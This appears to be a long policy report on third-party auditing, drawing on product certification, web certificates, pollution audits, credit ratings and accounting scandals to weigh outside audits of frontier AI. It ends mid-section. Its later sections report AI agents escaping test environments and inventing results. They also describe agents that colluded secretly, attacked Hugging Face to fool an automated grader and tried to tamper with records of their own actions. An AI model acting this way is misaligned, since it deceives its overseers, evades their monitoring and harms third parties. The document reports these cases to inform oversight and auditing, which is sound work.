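No general law required the UL label at first. Manufacturers sought it because insurers, city electrical inspectors and later large retailers asked for it. By 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried the label, and UL says its marks now appear on over 22 billion products a year. These figures show that manufacturers want the label, but not how many fires it has prevented.

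UL's checks did not prevent a long-running failure in circuit breakers, which cut off the current before an overloaded wire can start a fire. Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of breakers in the United States with the UL label. In 1980 its new owner, Reliance Electric, told the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission that many of them did not fully meet UL's requirements, and the commission's own tests confirmed this. Reliance maintained that the breakers were safe in normal household use. The commission closed its investigation in 1983 without deciding whether they were, because finding out would have cost several million dollars. A New Jersey court later found that Federal Pacific had knowingly sold breakers that it had not tested to the standard on their labels.

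So a manufacturer could deceive UL for years, despite a public standard and factory visits. The problem came to light when the company's new owner reported it.

### Website identity

When someone types in a bank's web address, the browser has to check that the computer that answers belongs to the bank. It relies on a certificate, a small file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Every browser uses a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

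This is also a client-pays arrangement, since website owners choose the authority and have usually paid it. Most of the people who depend on its checks have never heard of it. Almost any authority on the list could vouch for any site, so a single careless one put every site at risk.

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began as a collaboration among notaries, was such a risk. Accountants had audited it and certified that it met a European standard, and the Dutch government used its certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the security firm Fox-IT's reconstruction of the break-in that destroyed it. An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the segment with the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July. It cancelled the false certificates it knew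 about and hired a security company, but it did not warn the browser makers. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the problem.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites. For weeks, attackers used it to pose as Google to roughly 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran, and could have read their email and collected their passwords. A user in Iran noticed because Google's browser, Chrome, had an extra check for Google's own sites and showed him a warning. People whose browsers lacked that check got no such warning. The user posted about the warning, and the certificate became public on 28 August.

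Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not tell whether there were more. The intruder had controlled all eight signing servers, which also stored the signing records. Investigators found signs of tampering, so a certificate's absence from the records did not show that it had never been issued. De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* recounts that browser makers rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates and that the company went bankrupt.

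### How a public log works

DigiNotar had held the only full record of what it had signed. In 2013 the Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published the design for a system called Certificate Transparency, which puts that record in public. It works like this:

1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
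2. The authority puts these promises into the finished certificate. A browser that finds none shows the user a warning instead of the website.
3. The logs add the certificate to their lists. They can add entries but never remove or change them.
4. Independent monitors read the logs and alert the owner of a name when a new certificate for it appears.

A dishonest log might break its promise or try to delete an entry later. The design lets outsiders catch this by means of a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Even a tiny change in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Suppose that a log holds four certificates with fingerprints h1, h2, h3 and h4. The log combines them in pairs and then combines the results:

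h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the log includes the third certificate, the operator only has to supply h4 and h12. Anyone can calculate h3 from the certificate, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine h12 with h34, and check whether the result matches the published root. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof needs one more fingerprint, so about 30 are enough for a log of a billion certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log begins with everything in yesterday's. The operator could still show different people different versions of the log, but they would find out if they compared roots.

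Google, the internet company Cloudflare and several certificate authorities run logs at their own expense, and some monitors are free. No law requires any of this. Browser makers enforce the system because they can reject an authority's certificates, which would block most visitors to its customers' sites. Chrome required logging for the most thoroughly vetted class of certificates from 2015 and for all new certificates from the end of April 2018. Apple followed later that year.

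### The fall of Symantec

The system's first big test came in September 2015, before it was complete, when Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The issuer was a subsidiary of Symantec, whose brands accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates at the start of that year. Symantec said that staff had created the certificate during internal testing. It searched its records and reported 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' permission. Google found more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec searched again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domain names that nobody had registered. Google then demanded that Symantec log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

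In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a small certificate-monitoring business, found more suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs. They came from outside partners that Symantec had allowed to approve applications. Google concluded that Symantec had supervised these partners so poorly that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 were improper and that none had harmed anyone. The figures differ because Google counted certificates that nobody could vouch for, whether or not they were false. Accounting firms also audited Symantec during these years, and their reports for 2014–15 and 2015–16 contained qualifications about the test certificates and access controls, among other things.

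Browser makers withdrew trust from Symantec's certificates in stages to give websites time to replace them. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017, and by the end of 2018 the main browsers had stopped accepting the old certificates. Browser makers could drop even an authority this large because website owners could buy equivalent certificates elsewhere and the evidence against it was public.

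Public evidence helps only if somebody checks it. Starting in early 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued a dozen certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. Microsoft trusted Fina, though Chrome and Firefox did not. The certificates appeared in the public logs but attracted no public attention until September 2025. Cloudflare runs a log and sells a monitoring service, yet it admitted that it had failed to notice them.

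The logs also gave browser makers great influence. Google helped design the system, runs logs, makes the most popular browser and now issues certificates. In the Symantec case, outsiders could at least check Google's accusations against the same public entries.

### How far the precedents fit frontier AI

In all three industries, the checks worked best when someone could refuse to do business with a producer that failed. Meat inspectors could keep a plant's products out of other states, insurers could refuse to cover a building with unapproved wiring, and browser makers could block visitors from a website. None had to prove in court that the producer had caused harm. No outsider yet has comparable routine power over a frontier AI company.

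The power to stop a producer would be harder to use against an AI developer, because there are so few of them. When FSIS closed the Boar's Head plant, shoppers could buy another company's ham. Customers who have built their business around one developer's model may find it harder to switch, and a government that depends on the model may hesitate to stop a release. But the small number of developers would also make close inspection easier. Federal meat inspectors had to cover more than 700 establishments by 1907, whereas a team of outside checkers could work permanently inside each leading AI company.

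A permanent presence may be necessary in any case, because an AI system, unlike a fire door built to the 1903 standard, changes quickly after release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want each finding to lapse once the conditions behind it no longer hold. The proposal comes largely from people who work on AI evaluation and auditing, including an employee of UL Solutions, so some of them could gain from more demand for such work.

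Certificate Transparency could also publish its evidence more safely than AI checkers can. A website gives its certificate to every visitor, so putting a copy in a public log usually reveals little. But thieves or terrorists could use much of the evidence about an AI model's safety. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publication alone cannot justify trust in frontier AI, and that outside experts need secure access to confidential material. The public would then have to trust those experts, something the public logs largely spared web users from doing.

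Checkers in the older industries also learned what to look for. UL took nine years to get from its first test report to its first published standard, but a test can show whether a fire door holds back flames for long enough. Google could say with certainty whether it had asked for a certificate. AI specialists still disagree about which dangers matter most and how to measure them, and there are no settled rules for how developers should treat outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues found that the terms mostly come from private contracts that the public seldom sees, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it others can read.

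## Why do some outside checkers get captured while others hold?

An outside expert's word can replace a developer's only if the expert honestly reports what the developer would prefer to hide. When clients pay their own checkers, a strict checker risks losing clients to a lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists and the local regulator changed the rules for half the factories in a group and compared them with the rest.

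### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report it to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that could cost 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements.

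Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and put them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
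3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

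Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 28.8% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new rules the rate was 23.4 percentage points lower, or about 5%. The old-rule auditors were least accurate on soot and dust from boilers, reporting that 7% of readings exceeded the limit when the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

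Nine audit firms in 2009 and fifteen in 2010 worked under both sets of rules at once. They too reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the new-rule plants were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the board punished extreme violations much more harshly. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the board's actions were closure notices or orders to cut off a utility such as electricity, compared with under 10% when a plant was less than 50% over. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator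 to act on them.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, though two results offer hints. Reported pollution at the new-rule plants jumped at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, and auditors at old-rule plants became more accurate after a back-check on one of their clients. But the study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

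The Gujarat results are harder to apply to AI. A back-check works in Gujarat because two honest engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. Two honest teams who test the same model for dangerous abilities may get different results, so a mismatch would not prove that either had lied. Random assignment also achieves less with a handful of developers and few qualified auditors than with Gujarat's hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. The experiment is good evidence that the same auditors report more truthfully under better incentives, but it provides no evidence that an AI auditor with good incentives would know what to look for.

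Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. India's national audit rules, issued in August 2025, also assign auditors at random. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, two law students object that a government officer's report overrides the auditor's when they conflict, and that nobody has to publish the audits.

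### The auditor's inequality

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and cares only about money. Reporting it may cost the auditor the client, while hiding it costs nothing unless somebody checks. Honesty pays when

b × P ≥ F

Here b is the chance of a back-check, P is the penalty for a false report, and F is the fees the auditor would risk by telling the truth. If F is $2 million, the penalty must reach $40 million when b is 5%, but only $8 million when b is 25%.

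These figures assume that a back-check always exposes a false report. If back-checks expose only half of false reports, the penalty has to double. Shavell's limit on liability applies to auditors too, since an audit firm worth $10 million cannot lose $40 million.

A client that cannot choose or dismiss its auditor has no fees to withhold. This brings F, on the other side of the inequality, close to zero, so even rare back-checks with modest penalties can keep the auditor honest. The client could still offer a bribe or a well-paid job, which is why Gujarat's random assignment also needed back-checks.

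### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level after it began charging issuers. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fees were higher or the credit quality was lower.

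Ratings can be higher without being less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same switch and finds that issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. A company may well show more of its books to an agency it has hired, which could explain the improvement.

This kinder reading fits ordinary corporate bonds better than the mortgage securities of the 2000s, which bundled thousands of home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of that year's top-rated securities were later downgraded. A few investment banks arranged many of these deals, so each could take a lot of business to another agency. Investors also had little past record to judge the agencies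 by, because the products were new and their faults stayed hidden until house prices fell. Frontier AI has both problems, because checkers have few potential clients and harms may not appear until it is too late to correct the rating.

Payments for other services seem especially likely to bias a checker. In India, rating agencies that also sold an issuer services unrelated to ratings rated its securities 0.3 notches higher, on average, than other agencies did. Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so the higher ratings did not simply reflect better information.

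Competition between credit rating agencies does not seem to have helped. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P issued higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) disputes this and finds no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after allowing for hidden differences between industries. Given either result, it would be unwise to expect competition to make AI auditors stricter.

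Going back to charging investors for credit ratings isn't enough either, because an investor who already owns a bond would like it to be rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that this preference can bias ratings too. The bias was smaller where the rated company had more sophisticated investors, presumably because they could notice it.

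### Does a good name keep an auditor honest?

Auditors and rating agencies often reply that their good name is all they have to sell. If so, P is enormous even without a fine, because a checker caught lying would lose every client. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) summarises the critics' answer: payment by issuers distorts ratings, except to the extent that fear for their reputation or fear of regulators deters the agencies. The aftermath of 2008 supports the critics. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. But borrowers needed ratings and had few other places to get them, and the three big agencies still dominate the market.

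Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, lost its business after the Enron scandal. It had audited the energy company since the 1980s and approved accounts that hid large debts in partnerships. Enron corrected four years of accounts in November 2001 and went bankrupt the next month. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking questions, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

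Fear of losing its business should have been enough to keep Andersen honest. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, over half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion a year. If exposure meant losing all that revenue, honesty was the more profitable choice once the chance of exposure passed 0.6%.

But the firm did not make the decision as a whole. Enron was a large part of the Houston office's business, and the partners there would have suffered most if it had left, while a scandal would hurt 85,000 employees around the world. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass from its Enron work. Bass was an in-house accounting specialist who had objected to some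 of Enron's methods. The inequality has to hold for the person who signs the report, whose F and P can be very different from the firm's.

Many captured checkers may have believed their own reports. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives still reduced bias among pollution auditors in Gujarat, but auditors have less room to deceive themselves about a pollution reading than when judging complicated accounts or whether a model is safe enough to release.

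A good reputation can also mean different things to different people. Under Gujarat's old rules, an auditor could win business by becoming known among factory owners for leniency. The researchers also found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices there, so there was some demand for honest audits, but evidently not enough to prevent lenient ones.

### After Enron

Before Enron collapsed, the big US audit firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave a clean report on the quality controls of Andersen, Enron's auditor, within weeks of the bankruptcy. In 2002 Congress replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the SEC that inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. The same law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also had a committee of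 independent directors choose the auditor instead of the managers, though the company still pays for the audit.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. China and several other countries long refused to admit the PCAOB's inspectors. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because the auditors were not randomly assigned to countries.

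Inspections lose much of their value if the auditor knows in advance which audits will be inspected. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and, through them, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Its staff then used the lists to revise the files for those audits. The firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and other misconduct.

The PCAOB's headline measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose most of these audits because of their risk, so the figure does not describe audits in general. The rates below are for the four largest firms combined and come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) and Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*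 (2026).

| Year of inspection | Share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The latest figure could mean that audits have improved or that the inspectors have become more lenient. Ernst & Young (EY), whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, also presents the decline as meaningful progress.

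In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical of the results. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and he puts the odds that chance explains the year's drop at 1 in 14,000. The House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, but the Senate dropped the plan. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce staff. The new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but he calls this speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

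Outsiders cannot judge the PCAOB from its published reports alone. They have no second set of inspections to compare with the PCAOB's, like the second set of measurements that researchers in Gujarat used to judge the auditors. Some of the PCAOB's findings are also secret, because by law it may publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, as its report on KPMG explains (PCAOB, 2026).

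The PCAOB's direction in late 2026 is mixed. In August it planned to close its office for investors' interests, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). In November it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026). Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history suggests such a body would need protection from its political overseers as well as from the firms it inspects.

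### Breast implants

Even a checker that has not been captured can fail if it sees only what the client has prepared. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a certificate from an approved body to sell breast implants in Europe, and in 1997 it hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. PIP later filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

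TÜV Rheinland visited the implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice every time. Employees hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The inspectors checked the quality system's paperwork but never examined PIP's purchase records or ordered tests on the implants. The records might have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French health inspectors found the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

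TÜV Rheinland said that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the rules gave certifiers no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although certifiers had to act on signs that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. EU law now requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

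This record can be explained without assuming that any inspector was corrupt. The fees PIP paid were tiny for a company of TÜV Rheinland's size, and a larger penalty would have achieved little as long as inspectors had no duty to look where the evidence was. But a certifier that demanded surprise visits when its competitors did not might have had trouble winning clients, so having clients pay for their own inspections may have helped keep those inspections narrow.

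### Factory audits and the Bangladesh Accord

TÜV Rheinland also worked in Bangladesh, where Western clothing brands relied on private audits of their suppliers. In 2012 it audited a garment factory in the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka and described the quality of the construction as good. The owner had added upper floors without permission. Cracks appeared in the building on 23 April 2013, but managers ordered frightened workers back inside. It collapsed the next day, killing 1,134 people. TÜV Rheinland later said that the audit covered working conditions and that its auditors were not structural engineers. If so, the brands had relied on an audit that did not assess the most serious danger to the workers, which was the building's structure.

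In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, a few weeks after the factory received an international certificate for working conditions. The management researchers Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill later analysed nearly 17,000 factory audits from many countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and when one of them had been to the factory before. The audits differed in other ways too, but the pattern is what the inequality predicts.

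Three weeks after the collapse, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. It differed from the old audits in almost every respect:

- The Accord hired the engineers, and the brands paid for them through fees based on how much they bought. Factories could neither choose their inspectors nor dismiss them.
- The engineers examined the buildings, the wiring and the fire exits, and the Accord published their reports and each factory's progress on repairs.
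- If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
- The agreement was legally binding. Unions took two brands to arbitration for failing to get their suppliers to carry out repairs in time, and one of them settled for $2.3 million in 2018.

By October 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems, many of them in buildings that private auditors had already visited. By 2020 factories had fixed around nine in ten of the problems from the first inspections. The Accord was not solely responsible for making buildings safer, since the government and a separate group of North American brands were inspecting factories at the same time, and no one ran a controlled comparison. The Accord's inspections also did not cover boilers at first. It added them after a boiler exploded in 2017 at Multifabs, a factory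 it had inspected, and killed 13 people.

Factory owners resented the inspectors, and a court case in Bangladesh nearly forced the Accord to leave. In June 2020 it handed its work there to a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, whose board has equal numbers of seats for factory owners, brands and unions. The brands' obligations continue under an International Accord, which also covers Pakistan. The current version began in November 2023 and runs for three years, with automatic renewal for three more. In 2026 a binding agreement still backs the inspections, but the owners of the inspected factories have a say in running them. This makes capture easier than in 2013, though the owners cannot outvote the brands and unions together.

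### Six design features

The cases differ on six points, all of which a government or an industry can decide when it sets up a system of checks. Later sections use the same six to judge proposals for AI.

| Design feature | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | Bond issuers take their business to the agency they prefer | Software assigns Gujarat's auditors at random |
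| Who pays it | Enron paid Andersen for the audit and for consulting | Brands paid for the Accord's engineers |
| What it may see | PIP prepared its factory for announced visits | Accord engineers examined the building itself |
| Who re-checks it | Big audit firms reviewed one another | Independent engineers repeated a fifth of Gujarat's readings |
| What is published | Brands and factories kept audit reports to themselves | The Accord put inspection reports online |
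| What follows from a bad finding | A factory that lost one buyer could look for another | Every brand in the Accord had to stop buying |

Improving one feature may achieve little if the others stay weak. Duflo and colleagues point out that back-checks alone give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately while plants can still rehire lenient ones, and that random assignment alone fails if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. Access does not make up for a lack of independence either, as became clear when Boeing's own employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

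A very strong feature of a checking system can sometimes make up for a weak one. Certificate authorities are still paid by their clients, but Certificate Transparency's public logs make wrongly issued certificates from any of them easier to detect. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, likewise left clients paying their auditors and relied on re-checking the audits, so its value depends heavily on how strict its inspectors are in a given year.

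For frontier AI, some of these features could also be changed sooner than others. A legislature could pass a single law that stops developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Back-checking the auditors' work won't be useful until there are tests that two honest teams can run on the same model and get the same answer.

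## What can an outside auditor of an AI company find out?

An auditor with good access can check a lot about an AI company, even without a reliable test of how dangerous its models are. They can find out whether staff ran the tests described in a system card, whether managers followed their own rules before a release, and whether customers are using the same model that staff tested. Such access could have settled some of the disputes over developers' promises. An auditor could have checked OpenAI's records to see how much of its computing capacity went to the safety team it had promised 20%, and Google's release records to see whether Deep Think was running on an unannounced model.

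### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four kinds of risk. People may misuse a system, for example to attack computer networks. The system may do harm its developer never intended. Thieves may steal the model or its users' data. Wide use of AI may also cause social harm, such as addiction to chatbots. For each risk, auditors would judge the company against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

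The proposal is to audit whole companies, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge its developer. A developer runs many models, including research versions and internal tools that may have wider permissions than the product on sale. It may protect its public service well but secure the model weights poorly. Components that are safe on their own can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do damage when other software links many of its actions into a longer task.

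Auditors would examine each company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. To understand its decision-making, they would look at who can stop a release, what happened after past incidents, and whether staff cut corners. Brundage and colleagues argue that knowing how a company is run helps an auditor judge how far to trust its documents.

### The four assurance levels

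An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The table summarises the four levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they can miss |
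|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
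| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test records; computing records; staff from several departments | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; relevant internal messages; anything else the auditors ask for | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
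| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word about anything they cannot test. They would typically report that in three weeks they saw no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to the breast implant maker PIP had a similar weakness.

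AAL-2 auditors gather most of the evidence themselves, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests. Suppose a company reported 200 tests and misdescribed five of them. An auditor who repeated 20 randomly chosen tests would have a 59% chance of missing all five. Repeating 60 would cut that chance to 16% but take three times the work. These odds hold only if the auditor picks the sample.

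To find a hidden training run, AAL-3 auditors would also need to account for the company's computing power. If a developer has 100,000 AI chips and its records show what 85,000 of them did last month, the auditors can ask about the other 15,000. If the company refuses to answer without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. They also say that from AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit.

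AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers would examine the same company, and employees could earn a bounty for exposing hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level of assurance to verify an agreement on AI safety.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, the best assessments reached AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment was heavy, but they called both dates uncertain.

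### The first assessments inside the companies

Much of the practical experience comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier AI. Three of its staff contributed to the assurance-level proposal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to extensive unpublished information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

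METR has also contradicted a company that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that AI could take over AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk. An expert can find this kind of fault by reading the report, without testing the model.

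### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

The most thoroughly documented outside inquiry at an AI company so far is an incident investigation, narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company agreed to let two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, gives their findings and the terms they worked under.

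- **Time.** OpenAI first offered two days on its premises. It invited the investigators back twice, for two days each time, after they raised questions about the data.
- **Money.** METR took no fee, which is its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.
- **Scope.** OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of them at OpenAI's request.
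- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators could describe the terms and state whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions.

OpenAI used its right to redact the investigators' report. The private version quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved. But the investigators state that, apart from any redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

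### What the investigators added

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart during the test. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The inquiry also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. Early accounts said that they wanted the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed that a grader would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, so the effort was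 unnecessary.

In every case the investigators saw, the agents wanted to trick the automated grader rather than people. Better protection for answer keys would do little to stop agents with that aim. The investigators also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions.

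In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) compared the inquiry with OpenAI's own technical report. He found the outside account far more revealing, and thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because the investigators' work informed its report, but it is some evidence that outsiders will describe behaviour less blandly than a company would.

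About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. An auditor who examined only the products OpenAI sold would have missed that model.

### What the investigators could not examine

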